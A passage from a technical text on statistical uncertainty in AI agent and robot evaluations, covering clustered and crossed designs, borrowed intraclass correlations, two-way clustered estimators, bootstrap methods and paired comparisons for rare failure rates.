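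About two thirds of the tests without a bad scene have two failures or fewer, and nearly all of their intervals end below the true rate. These misses alone occur in about 24% of all tests. The small-sample corrections barely help. For 20 equal clusters, the $G/(G-1)$ factor and the t quantile together widen a symmetric interval by only about 10%, and CR2 widens it no further. The t quantile is also based on the assumption that scene totals are roughly normal, but here most are near zero and a few are very large.

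An analyst can detect part of this problem by calculating each scene's share of the sum of squares. If one scene dominates, adding scenes would help far more than applying another correction. But if the sample is missing the bad scenes, the shares look evenly spread and the analyst can't detect the problem from the data.

### Which level to cluster at

Clusters are often nested. For example, a robot may make several attempts at each object layout, with several layouts in each building. Clustering by building also accounts for the similarity between attempts at one layout, because those attempts are all in the same building, but it leaves fewer clusters than clustering by layout.

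Bottomley, Kirby and colleagues (2016), in *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, studied this trade-off with malaria data on 428 children from 209 households in six villages. The odds ratio for infection, comparing children who used bed nets with those who didn't, was 0.90. Its 95% interval was 0.50 to 1.63 when they clustered by household and 0.30 to 2.76 when they clustered by village. In simulations based on these data, the household intervals covered the true value 68% of the time and the village intervals 85%. The village intervals did better despite having only six clusters, but their coverage was still below 95% with both the $G/(G-1)$ factor and t quantiles.

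Bottomley and colleagues generally recommend clustering at the highest level. In their simulations, household clustering did better only when there were few villages, the disease hardly varied between them, and nearly everyone in a village had the same value of the risk factor. Comparing two software versions would resemble that last condition if each building ran only one version.

The right level of clustering also depends on what will be new when the agent is in use. If a coding agent will work on new issues in the same software projects, the issues can serve as clusters, but if it will work on new projects, each project should be a cluster. The 60 requests in *EU-Agent-Bench* cover six areas of law, but Lichkovski and colleagues chose those areas deliberately and gave each ten requests. Clustering by area would make sense only if the six areas represented a larger set.

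### GSM-Symbolic and SWE-bench with few sources

A benchmark may have hundreds of problems that come from only a few sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how this affects error bars by repeatedly drawing small tests from large sets of existing results. The average over each full set was known, so Qiu could count how often the error bars contained it.

GSM-Symbolic turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. Qiu used 250 templates with 20 variants each, and had a small mathematics model answer every variant 64 times. Each test used 100 problems, 16 of the 64 attempts at each, and the same mix of difficulty levels. Only the number of templates changed between tests. The score, which was the share of attempts that succeeded, had an intraclass correlation of 0.74 between variants of the same template, so a second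 variant added little information to the first.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The naive interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, while the true spread more than tripled. With ten templates, the interval contained the true value only about half the time. The cluster bootstrap, the resampling counterpart of a clustered standard error, redraws whole templates from the test. Its intervals contained the true value much more often, but ten templates were still too few to reach 95% coverage.

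SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software issues from 12 code repositories. Qiu took the published results of 129 agents and drew 40 issues at a time. The typical correlation within a repository was only about 0.035, so concentrating the issues in a few repositories had less effect. The standard deviation rose from 7.1 points for 40 random issues to 9.0 for 20 issues from each of two repositories. Even with all 40 from one repository, the naive interval covered the full-benchmark score 83% of the time.

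The cluster bootstrap did far worse here, with coverage of 91% for eight repositories, 82% for four, 53% for two and 0% for one. The clustered formula also fails in this way. With a single cluster, the residuals always sum to zero, so the estimated variance is zero whatever the agent did. With two equal clusters, the t multiplier of 12.7 would allow for the uncertainty, but the interval would usually be too wide to use.

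### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

A test with one or two sources cannot show how much sources differ, but earlier results sometimes can. Qiu's remedy is to estimate the intraclass correlation $\hat\rho$ from data outside the test and multiply the width of the naive interval by

$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\hat\rho}$$

where $V$ is the number of problems per source. This is the square root of the design effect. For ten templates with ten variants each, the multiplier is $\sqrt{1+9\times0.74}\approx2.8$. It turns the naive standard error of 3.4 points into 9.4, close to the measured 9.2.

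For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated the correlation from 15 original questions and tested it on the other 85. For SWE-bench, Qiu estimated it from ten randomly chosen agents and applied it to the other 119. The wider intervals covered the full score 93–98% of the time on GSM-Symbolic and 94–95% on SWE-bench, even when all the SWE-bench issues came from one repository. Estimating the correlation from three earlier agents worked nearly as well as using ten.

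The same data can help with planning. Qiu estimated that 20 issues from each of two repositories are about as informative as 26 issues chosen at random. Such predictions need a finite-population correction when a test uses a large share of the available sources. If a test draws $t$ of $T$ sources, the correction multiplies the between-source variance by $1-t/T$, which is zero when the test includes every source. Without it, Qiu's predictions of how much concentrating a test in fewer sources would raise the standard deviation were 13–21% too low on GSM-Symbolic and 25–35% too high on SWE-bench. The correction applies only to the average over a fixed set of sources. For predicting how an agent would do on a new repository, a test that uses all 12 repositories still has only 12 clusters.

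### Where the borrowed correlation fails

The remedy did not work for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage on GSM-Symbolic was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The estimated correlation had a median of 0.28 but ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which 15 questions were used to estimate it. Qiu suggests that 15 questions are too few to estimate the correlation well for this kind of score, or that the simple multiplier omits something that matters more for pass@16. The chance of at least one failure in 16 rollouts is the same kind of quantity, so a safety test that reports it could have the same problem.

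The correlation also differs between agents. Across the SWE-bench submissions, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.007 to 0.073, so a borrowed figure suits a typical agent better than an unusual one. Qiu tested only one model on GSM-Symbolic, so there is no evidence that its correlation would suit another model. Qiu also left out SWE-bench agents that resolved fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the issues. Neither experiment shows that the remedy works for failures as rare as 2%.

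A wider interval does not correct a biased estimate. Qiu gave each eligible repository the same chance of selection, although some contain far more issues than others. This lowered the average SWE-bench score by three to four points.

The remedy can also look better than it is when the test data share original questions with the data used to estimate the borrowed correlation. GSM-Symbolic has easier and harder templates based on the same original questions. Qiu first separated the templates by difficulty level, so most of the questions used to estimate the correlation also appeared in the test data. Separating them by original question left the single-attempt results unchanged but lowered pass@16 coverage with ten templates from 80% to 76%. Part of that drop may have come from estimating the correlation from fewer distinct questions.

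Finally, the formula can fit well even when the sources are not what makes the scores vary. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has no source labels, so Qiu grouped it by subject and difficulty. When each test drew 12 of the 35 groups, the naive interval covered the full score 58% of the time, and correcting it with a borrowed correlation of 0.40 raised coverage to 95%. But the scores varied because some tests happened to get harder problems. When Qiu fixed the mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the naive interval's coverage was 99%. A driving test whose proportion of night scenes changes from run to run would have the same problem, and fixing that proportion in advance would be better than widening the error bar.

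## Rollouts that share both a scene and an opponent

Many tests use the same few opponents in every scene, and clustering by scene is then not enough. Suppose a driving agent meets each of five simulated drivers at each of 40 junctions. Rollouts at the same junction share its layout, and rollouts against the same driver share that driver's habits, even if the junctions are unrelated. Grouping by junction alone or by driver alone therefore leaves some related rollouts in different groups.

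Statisticians call this a crossed design. It has no highest level at which to cluster, unlike a design with layouts nested within buildings. Crossing is also common in tests of language models, where one simulated user may talk to the agent in every task, or several models may attempt every task through the same few scaffolds. Seeds can be crossed with scenes too. If the 400-episode example used traffic seeds 0 to 19 in every scene, each seed would link 20 rollouts, one from each scene.

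### Scene, opponent and leftover variance

Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the agent fails in scene $i$ against opponent $j$, and 0 otherwise. We can split it into four parts:

$$y_{ij} = p + s_i + o_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $p$ is the population failure rate, $s_i$ is the amount by which scene $i$ raises or lowers the risk, and $o_j$ does the same for opponent $j$. The leftover $e_{ij}$ covers chance and any tendency for one opponent to be especially troublesome in one scene. With $S$ scenes, $K$ opponents and one rollout for each pair, the observed rate contains an average of $S$ scene effects, $K$ opponent effects and $SK$ leftovers. These are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

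$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_o^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{SK}$$

Suppose the driving agent fails 5% of the time, so a single rollout has variance $0.05\times0.95 = 0.0475$. If scenes and opponents each explain 10% of that, $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_o^2$ are both 0.00475, and $\sigma_e^2$ is 0.038. (The failure rate then has a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points between opponents, so most drivers cause few failures and an occasional one causes many.) For 40 scenes and 5 opponents:

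$$\frac{0.00475}{40}+\frac{0.00475}{5}+\frac{0.038}{200} = 0.00012+0.00095+0.00019 = 0.00126$$

The standard error is 3.5 points, and the 200 rollouts give as much information as 38 independent ones. Opponents account for a tenth of the variance of a single rollout but three quarters of the variance of the average, because there are only five of them.

The naive standard error is 1.5 points. Clustering by scene raises it only to 1.8, because every scene has the same five opponents. If those five are unusually aggressive, the agent fails more often in all 40 scenes. The scene-clustered formula uses only differences between scenes, so it leaves out this shared effect.

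| Design | Rollouts | True standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 scenes × 5 opponents | 200 | 3.5 |
| 80 scenes × 5 opponents | 400 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited scenes × 5 opponents | unlimited | 3.1 |
| 40 scenes × 10 opponents | 400 | 2.6 |
| 20 scenes × 10 opponents | 200 | 3.0 |
| 200 scenes, a new opponent in each | 200 | 1.5 |

Doubling the number of scenes barely helps. Halving it and using the saved rollouts on five more opponents helps more, without adding rollouts. If new opponents are easy to create, for example because a program can generate drivers with random habits, it is best to use a new one for every rollout. The naive formula is then correct, provided the scenes are all different too.

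### The two-way clustered estimator

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, extended clustered standard errors to crossed data. The analyst calculates the clustered variance three times, grouping the rollouts by scene, by opponent, and by each combination of the two, and then computes:

$$\widehat V = \widehat V_{\text{scene}}+\widehat V_{\text{opponent}}-\widehat V_{\text{scene and opponent}}$$

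The first two variances both include the residual products for rollouts that share a scene and an opponent, so subtracting the third removes the extra copy. With one rollout per combination, the subtracted term is the naive variance. In the driving example, the three terms average 0.00031, 0.00114 and 0.00023, which gives the correct standard error of 3.5 points.

To test the method, Cameron and colleagues took earnings records for 1.36 million American women over 21 years and invented a policy that applied in random states and years. A test at the 5% level should find an effect on earnings about 5% of the time. With standard errors that ignored clustering, the test found one in 93% of 1,000 trials. Clustering in only one way left the rate above 17%, and clustering by both state and year brought it down to 8.9%.

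That test had 50 states and 21 years. The method's theory requires many clusters in both dimensions. In simulations with ten clusters in each dimension, Cameron and colleagues got false positives 12.6% of the time instead of 5%, even with t quantiles. Increasing one dimension to 100 clusters lowered the rate only to 9.2%.

Five opponents are fewer than they tried, and the result is probably worse. The estimate of the opponent variance then comes from only five averages, so its relative standard error is about 70%. If opponent effects are roughly normal, the estimated total variance will be less than half the true value in about a quarter of tests. For rare failures, opponent effects tend to be lopsided, and the five may easily include none of the opponents that cause most of the failures.

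The variance estimate can even be negative. Suppose the driving agent fails ten times, in ten different scenes and twice against each opponent. The opponents' failure rates are identical, so their clustered variance is zero. Subtracting the naive variance of 0.00024 from the scene variance of 0.00019 then gives −0.00005, which has no standard error. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, simulated data with 15 clusters in one dimension and 12 in the other. When there was no correlation within clusters, 2.6% of the variance estimates were negative.

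Their simplest remedy is to use the largest of the two-way standard error and the two one-way standard errors. For the ten failures, that is the scene-clustered value of 1.4 points, which is usable but even smaller than the naive 1.5. Another option is to skip the subtraction. The variance then can't be negative, but it is about twice as large as it should be if scenes and opponents make no difference.

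MacKinnon and colleagues also propose a cluster jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. Combined with the largest-of-three rule, it kept false positives close to 5% in their main simulations, even when cluster sizes varied greatly. But for a plain failure rate from a balanced table, the jackknife gives exactly the same variance as the usual formula with its small-sample correction, so it helps only if some scenes or opponents have more rollouts than others.

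They recommend basing the t multiplier on the smaller number of clusters, which gives 2.78 for five opponents. Even if the standard error of 3.5 points were exactly right, a 5% failure rate would have a 95% interval of 0.7% to 30%, calculated on the log-odds scale.

Suppose the eight failures in the 400-episode example happened under eight different traffic seeds. The two-way standard error is then 1.45 points, slightly less than the 1.51 from clustering by scene, so there is no sign that some seeds are riskier than others. Under the largest-of-three rule, the standard error stays at 1.51 points.

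### The pigeonhole bootstrap

A bootstrap for crossed data has to redraw both scenes and opponents. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) puts the results in a table, which in our example has a row for each scene and a column for each opponent. Each redraw picks 40 rows and 5 columns at random with replacement and keeps the cells where they cross. If it picks a scene twice and an opponent three times, their shared rollout counts six times. The analyst calculates the failure rate in each redrawn table and uses the standard deviation of these rates as the standard error.

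Owen was motivated by a set of 100 million Netflix film ratings, where each rating shares a viewer with some ratings and a film with others. An ordinary bootstrap, which redraws individual ratings, would understate how much differences between films contribute to the variance of the average rating by a factor of about 56,200. In large tables, the pigeonhole bootstrap estimates the row and column contributions to the variance nearly correctly, but it triples the remaining contribution. Owen calls this mildly conservative, because that remainder is usually a small share of the total variance when there are many rows and columns.

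Exact formulas for small tables give an average pigeonhole variance of 0.00136 in the driving example, close to the true value of 0.00126 because two errors partly cancel. With only five columns, the opponent part is a fifth too low (0.00076 instead of 0.00095), while the leftover part is about two and a half times too high. For the ten evenly spread failures, where the two-way formula gave a negative variance, the pigeonhole standard error is 2.0 points. That is more sensible but still well below 3.5, because redrawing the same five opponents gives no information about a sixth.

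The small-table formulas come from *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (McCullagh, 2000). McCullagh also proved that, for crossed data, no bootstrap that chooses its redraws without looking at the outcomes can consistently estimate the variance of the average for every combination of row, column and leftover variance. Any such bootstrap gives a variance estimate that is a quadratic function of the data and is never negative, but every consistent quadratic estimator is sometimes negative, as the two-way formula is.

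Yet *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap is valid for averages in large tables. The two results are compatible. If scenes or opponents affect failure, the variance they cause dominates as the table grows, and the tripling of the leftover variance stops mattering. If neither has any effect, all the variance is leftover, and the bootstrap variance stays three times too large. An analyst seldom knows which case applies. Menzel's *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions* shows that no procedure, bootstrap or otherwise, can estimate the distribution of the average with uniform accuracy over all the possible kinds of two-way dependence.

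Some tests cross three things, such as scenes, opponents and training seeds. For these, Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, give each scene, opponent and seed its own random weight and multiply the three weights for each rollout. The estimate of the leftover variance can then be up to seven times too large, compared with three times when only scenes and opponents are crossed. They argue that this overestimate is far more acceptable than the huge underestimate that comes from ignoring the crossing.

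### When the opponents are a fixed list

If the agent will face only the five tested opponents once deployed, the choice of opponents adds no uncertainty. The term $\sigma_o^2/K$ drops out of the variance, and the standard error in the driving example is 1.8 points. Clustering by scene gives the same standard error, so that method is correct for the average over these five drivers and is wrong only when the estimate is meant to cover drivers in general.

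A factory robot that shares its bench with one particular second arm has a fixed list of one opponent. A coding agent sold with its company's own scaffold is similar, because the scaffold is part of the product. Human drivers and customers are not a fixed list, and neither are simulated ones if the aim is to predict how the agent will do with real people.

Testing against a single simulated user is therefore a serious limitation. With the variances above, a test of 200 scenes against one opponent estimates the failure rate across the population of opponents with a true standard error of about 7 points. Any standard error calculated from the test's own data would be about 1.5 points, because data from one opponent can't be used to measure how much opponents differ.

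Testers may also choose opponents deliberately, such as one cautious driver, one aggressive driver and one who ignores red lights. These are not a random sample of drivers, so $\sigma_o^2$ has no clear meaning. It is better to report a separate failure rate for each opponent.

### Models, scaffolds and tasks on agent leaderboards

On a leaderboard for language model agents, the scaffold often corresponds to the opponent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 rollouts from two collections of agent benchmarks. Most came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where 54 models attempted tasks from nine benchmarks through 13 scaffolds. Many combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold were missing, and each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds.

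They asked whether the ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and new scaffolds. Their measure of reliability runs from 0, when differences between scores are all noise, to 1, when they all reflect lasting differences between models. With $n_t$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, it is:

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MT}^2/n_t+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a+\sigma_e^2/(n_tn_a)}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ reflects tasks that suit some models better than others, and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ reflects scaffolds that suit some models better than others. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain $n_t$. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a 300-task web browsing benchmark, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

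The fixed-list distinction makes a large difference. Rankings of complete systems (a model with its scaffold) had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of models alone. So a leaderboard can be a good guide to which product to buy without reliably showing which model is best. Hardy and colleagues also calculate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using only one, would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

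These figures are not error bars for a failure rate. The formula leaves out the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because that effect changes every model's failure rate but not the ranking. The variances are also on the log-odds scale, and a low reliability can simply mean that the models being compared are about equally good.

Having two or three scaffolds causes the same problem as having five opponents. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement between rankings from different scaffolds at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The evidence that scaffolds matter there is fairly strong, but the size of their effect is quite uncertain.

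### Votes from the same judge

In an arena, two agents attempt the same task and a human judge picks the better result without knowing which agent produced it. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for agents that operate a computer desktop. Its model gives each agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers agent $i$ to agent $j$ to $e^{\theta_i}/(e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j})$. Many votes involve the same agent, but the list of agents is fixed and the model has a strength for each.

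One judge may cast many votes and consistently favour, say, fast agents over careful ones, so Kovuru and Jannu cluster by judge. For each judge, they add up the differences between actual and predicted votes, then use the size of these totals to calculate the standard errors. Clustering by task would not help in this arena, because users submit each task once, so every cluster would contain a single comparison.

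The arena publishes intervals only if there are more judges than agents. Kovuru and Jannu give an invented example with five agents and 211 votes, where the arena would publish ordinary intervals if 211 different people cast the votes but none if three people cast them all. Withholding intervals is also reasonable for tests with very few opponents.

### Comparing two agents on the same scenes and seeds

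Sharing conditions makes one agent's failure rate harder to estimate, but it makes two agents easier to compare. Suppose an old agent and a new one each run once in the same $n$ scenes, and let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be 1 if the old and new agents fail in scene $i$. The estimated difference in failure rates is the average of $A_i-B_i$. If scenes are independent draws, its variance is:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

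The covariance is zero when each agent runs in separate scenes and usually positive when the agents share scenes. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra runs, but assumes that the remaining chance variation is unrelated between the two models.

Sharing a seed can add to the covariance if the seed produces the same events in both runs. For example, a pedestrian may step into the road in front of both agents, in a scene that was already hard. Once one agent brakes earlier than the other, though, the traffic may develop differently, and the seed's remaining random numbers may no longer produce the same events for both. This does not bias the comparison, but it reduces its precision.

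For rare failures, each variance is close to the failure rate itself, and the covariance is close to the probability $p_{AB}$ that both agents fail. The variance of the difference is therefore roughly:

$$\frac{p_A+p_B-2p_{AB}}{n}$$

The numerator is the share of scenes in which exactly one agent fails. Statisticians call these scenes discordant. Here is an invented test with 1,000 scenes:

| | New agent fails | New agent succeeds |
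|---|---|---|
| **Old agent fails** | 10 | 10 |
| **Old agent succeeds** | 2 | 978 |

The old agent fails in 20 scenes and the new one in 12, a difference of 0.8 percentage points. If we ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 0.56 points and the p-value about 0.15. The paired standard error is 0.35 points.

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the 12 discordant scenes. If the agents were equally likely to fail, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that failed in any of those scenes, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would be 0.04. The 978 scenes where both agents succeeded and the 10 where both failed don't help determine which agent is better, and another 10,000 scenes in which both succeed would leave the p-value unchanged. We need the total number of scenes only to calculate the size of the difference between the agents' failure rates.

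A large test can therefore contain very little evidence about which agent is better. With five discordant scenes, the two-sided p-value is 0.06 even if all five favour the new agent, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant scenes. Pairing helps only if the agents tend to fail in the same scenes. If one agent's 20 failures and the other's 12 were all in different scenes, there would be 32 discordant scenes, split 20 to 12, and the p-value would be about 0.22.

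McNemar's test assumes that the scenes are independent. If all ten scenes where only the old agent failed were the same junction under ten traffic seeds, they would be closer to one independent observation than to ten. With several rollouts per scene, the analyst can instead cluster the paired differences by scene, or by both scene and opponent in a crossed design.

When two agents face the same opponents, an opponent who raises both agents' failure rates equally has no effect on the difference between them. Suppose two agents with failure rates near 5% both run in the 40 scenes against the same five drivers, with the variances used earlier. If every scene and driver affects both agents equally and the remaining variation is independent between them, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 percentage points. It would be 5.0 points if each agent had a separate set of scenes and drivers.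 Five drivers may therefore be enough to show that the new agent is better, even though they are too few to estimate its failure rate precisely. But if the new agent does better than the old one against some drivers and worse against others, the comparison still depends on which five the testers chose.

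## Bootstrap intervals and the choice of what to resample

The formulas for clustered and crossed data work best for averages and the differences between them. Agent tests often report more complicated figures, such as failures per hour or the length of task an agent can handle. Analysts then usually turn to the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. It uses the test's own results as a stand-in for the population:

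1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the results, with replacement, so that some units appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the failure rate, or whatever figure the test reports, on the new dataset.
3. Repeat several thousand times. The standard deviation of the recomputed figures estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them is the percentile interval.

A bootstrap should resample the units that the testers drew independently and keep everything inside each unit together. If they picked 20 scenes at random and ran each one 20 times, the unit is the scene, and each time a scene is redrawn, all 20 of its rollouts are included.

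### Four ways to resample

All the draws below are with replacement.

```
SINGLE ROLLOUTS
repeat B times:
    draw n rollouts from all n
    record failures / rollouts

WHOLE CLUSTERS
repeat B times:
    draw S scenes from the S tested
    keep every rollout of each drawn scene
    record failures / rollouts

CLUSTERS, THEN ROLLOUTS WITHIN THEM
repeat B times:
    draw S scenes from the S tested
    for each drawn scene (afresh if it comes up twice):
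        draw as many of its rollouts as it has
    record failures / rollouts

WITHIN FIXED STRATA
repeat B times:
    for each stratum, always included once:
        draw as many of its units as it has
    record failures / rollouts

IN EVERY CASE
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded rates
```

A stratum is a group whose share of the test was fixed in advance. If the target is the rate on a fixed list of scenes, each scene is a stratum and the rollouts are the units to resample. If the testers chose 15 daytime scenes and 5 night scenes at random, day and night are the strata and the scenes are the units. Resampling 20 scenes from the combined list would let the number of night scenes vary, even though every repeat of the test would include exactly 5.

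For the 400-episode example, the four procedures give these results, calculated from exact probabilities rather than random redraws:

| What each redraw draws | Suitable target | Standard error (points) | 95% percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rollouts | Population rate, if every rollout had its own scene | 0.70 | 0.75% to 3.5% |
| Whole scenes | Population rate | 1.47 | 0% to 5.25% |
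| Scenes, then rollouts within them | Population rate, with some overstatement | 1.60 | 0% to 5.75% |
| Rollouts within each of the 20 scenes | Rate on these 20 scenes | 0.62 | 0.75% to 3.25% |

When we redraw whole scenes, the scene with six failures is missing from 36% of the redraws ($0.95^{20}$), appears once in 38%, and appears at least twice in the rest. The interval depends mostly on how often that scene is drawn. In 3.9% of redraws, all three scenes with failures are missing. That is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the interval is zero, even though an agent that has failed eight times cannot have a failure rate of zero. The upper end, 5.25%, is well below the 7.6% from the Wilson interval with 86 effective rollouts.

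### Why resampling every level can overstate the variance

It seems natural to copy the whole experiment by redrawing scenes and then rollouts. But the observed failure rates of the scenes already differ partly by chance, because each comes from only $m$ rollouts. Redrawing whole scenes therefore reproduces both the real differences between scenes and the chance within them. Redrawing the rollouts as well adds the within-scene chance a second time. With many scenes and many rollouts in each, the bootstrap variance averages about

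$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{S}+\frac{2\,\sigma_w^2}{Sm}$$

while the true variance has no factor of 2. If scenes did not differ at all, the variance would nearly double. The more the scenes differ, the less the extra term matters. In the running example, the second stage raises the variance by 18%.

Redrawing whole scenes understates the variance when there are few scenes, just as the uncorrected clustered formula does. Some overstatement can partly offset this, but the sizes of the two errors depend on different things, so it's safer to redraw whole scenes and apply the same $G/(G-1)$ correction.

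### After a clean run, every interval has zero width

Resampling scenes instead of rollouts does not help when a test has no failures. The improved agent had no failures in 400 rollouts, and all four procedures return an interval of 0% to 0%.

An automated report can easily print this interval next to the others, where it looks like the most precise result in the table. The report should instead print one of the upper bounds for zero failures, which for this agent range from 0.75% to 13.9% depending on the assumed correlation.

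### Other intervals from the same redraws

The percentile interval is the simplest way to use the redraws. Other intervals are more accurate in theory as samples grow, but they can give strange results when there are few clusters and failures are rare.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses different percentiles of the redraws than the percentile interval does. It shifts them if more or less than half of the redraws fall below the original estimate, and again if the data are skewed. For the 400-episode example, with scenes as the unit, the BCa interval runs from 0.25% to about 7% or 8%. Software packages differ in how they count redraws that exactly equal the estimate, and this alone moves the upper end by about one percentage point. The upper end also depends on the rare redraws that include the worst scene four or five times. BCa gives a more plausible range than the percentile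 interval here, but it adds no information about bad scenes.

The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap-t, divides each redraw's error by that redraw's own standard error:

$$t^* = \frac{\hat p^*-\hat p}{\mathrm{SE}^*}$$

The percentiles of $t^*$ then replace the usual plus or minus 1.96. This works well if the standard error is reasonably stable. In our example, the 3.9% of redraws without failures have a standard error of zero, so their $t^*$ is minus infinity and the interval has no upper limit. If the software drops those redraws without a warning, the upper limit is 12.6%.

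The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every scene in the data and randomly changes the signs of the residuals. A rollout's residual is its outcome minus the overall failure rate. For each scene, a coin flip determines whether all the residuals keep their signs or reverse them. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed the method in 2008 for regressions with between five and thirty clusters, where ordinary clustered tests gave too many false positives. Analysts normally use it with a studentised statistic and build an interval from all the failure rates that the test does not reject.

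Random sign flips give a symmetric distribution, while rare failures are highly skewed, so the method is weak here. In the 400-episode example, one scene's sign flip matters far more than the other 19. About half the artificial failure rates lie near 3.4%, because the worst scene kept its sign, and the rest lie near 0.6%, because its sign flipped. Flipping also turns a failure into an outcome of −0.96, which is impossible for a yes-or-no result. Econometricians have since developed versions for logistic regression, which suit yes-or-no outcomes better. With five clusters there are only 32 sign patterns, so the method cannot distinguish small p-values.

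Published tests of the bootstrap offer little guidance on rare, clustered failures. Bowyer and colleagues tested the ordinary bootstrap and Qiu tested the cluster bootstrap, but neither test included such failures. The wild cluster bootstrap is well regarded mainly for its results in regressions for outcomes such as earnings.

In the earlier example where 5% of scenes are bad, a 20-scene test often includes no bad scenes, and the percentile interval from redrawing scenes then usually lies entirely below the true rate. Direct calculation shows that this happens in about 30% of all tests, so the interval's coverage is at most about 70%.

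### Is it worth bootstrapping a plain failure rate?

Analysts disagree about whether redrawing clusters is worthwhile. Sceptics see thousands of redraws as a slow way to evaluate a one-line formula. For an average over clusters of equal size, the bootstrap standard error matches the one from the uncorrected clustered formula, apart from random noise due to the finite number of redraws. In the running example, both are 1.47 points.

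Defenders of the bootstrap value it because its interval can be asymmetric and never includes a negative failure rate. They also point out that the same few lines of code work for any summary statistic, so analysts don't have to derive a new formula each time and risk getting it wrong.

For a rare failure rate, the sceptics seem to have the better case. The percentile interval in our example is skewed in the right direction, but its lower end is impossible and its upper end is too low. A Wilson interval with an effective sample size avoids the first problem and reduces the second. The defenders are right about more complicated summaries, such as scores for an agent's individual steps.

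### Scoring the steps of a trajectory

A trajectory is the full record of one rollout, including each command, tool call and reply. Some evaluations score every step and report the share of steps with an error. Steps in one trajectory depend on each other, because an early mistake can cause errors throughout the rest of the run. The analyst should therefore resample whole trajectories, or whole tasks if the agent attempted each task several times.

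In an invented example, an agent completes 90 trajectories of 20 steps each without an error and gets lost in another 10, each with 60 steps and 12 errors. That makes 120 errors in 2,400 steps, or 5%. Resampling individual steps gives an interval of about 4.1% to 5.9%. Resampling whole trajectories gives an interval of about 2.7% to 7.3%, roughly two and a half times as wide.

The error rate here is a ratio of two random quantities, since the number of steps also changes from one redraw to the next. The bootstrap accounts for this if each redraw's errors are divided by that redraw's own steps. Weighting each trajectory equally would give an average of 2%, because the long, bad trajectories would count for less. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, so the report should make clear which one it gives.

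The bootstrap also works for medians, ratios of two agents' failure rates, and scores that combine several tests. It is harder to use for the failure rate of the worst scene. In the 400-episode example, the worst scene failed in 30% of its rollouts. If the target is the worst of these 20 scenes, redrawing rollouts within each scene gives an interval of 10% to 50%. The interval is useful here because one scene clearly stands out. If all 20 scenes had a true failure rate of 2%, the worst observed rate would still average about 9% by chance, and redrawing would not remove that bias.

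The bootstrap fails when the target is the failure rate in the worst scene the agent might meet in use, because resampling whole scenes can never give a worse scene than the worst one tested. The resulting interval is 0% to 30%.

### Robots that work without a reset

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (Holiday Robotics, 2026) describes seven simulated industrial tasks in which each job starts from whatever state the last one left, as it would in a factory. Most robot tests instead reset the scene before each attempt. In one of the seven tasks, a robot loads crates from a pallet onto a conveyor belt, and the crates return to the pallet after a scan, so the same crate can appear in several jobs. The paper treats the whole run as the unit of analysis because earlier jobs in a run affect the state in which later ones start.

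Suppose a robot does 100 jobs in each of ten runs. In one run it drops a crate that blocks the belt, and the next 40 jobs fail. All the other jobs succeed, so 4% of the 1,000 jobs fail. Bootstrapping by resampling jobs gives an interval of about 3% to 5%, while resampling whole runs gives 0% to 12%. The second interval is wider because all 40 failures came from one accident, and their number depended on how long the belt stayed blocked.

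The same dependence affects forecasts for a whole shift. Holiday Robotics calculates that a robot that succeeds at 95% of jobs would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time if outcomes were independent. If instead every job failed in 5% of shifts and none failed in the rest, the job success rate would still be 95%, but 95% of shifts would have no failures. An analyst can estimate either the job success rate or the share of shifts without failures from the same data by redrawing runs.

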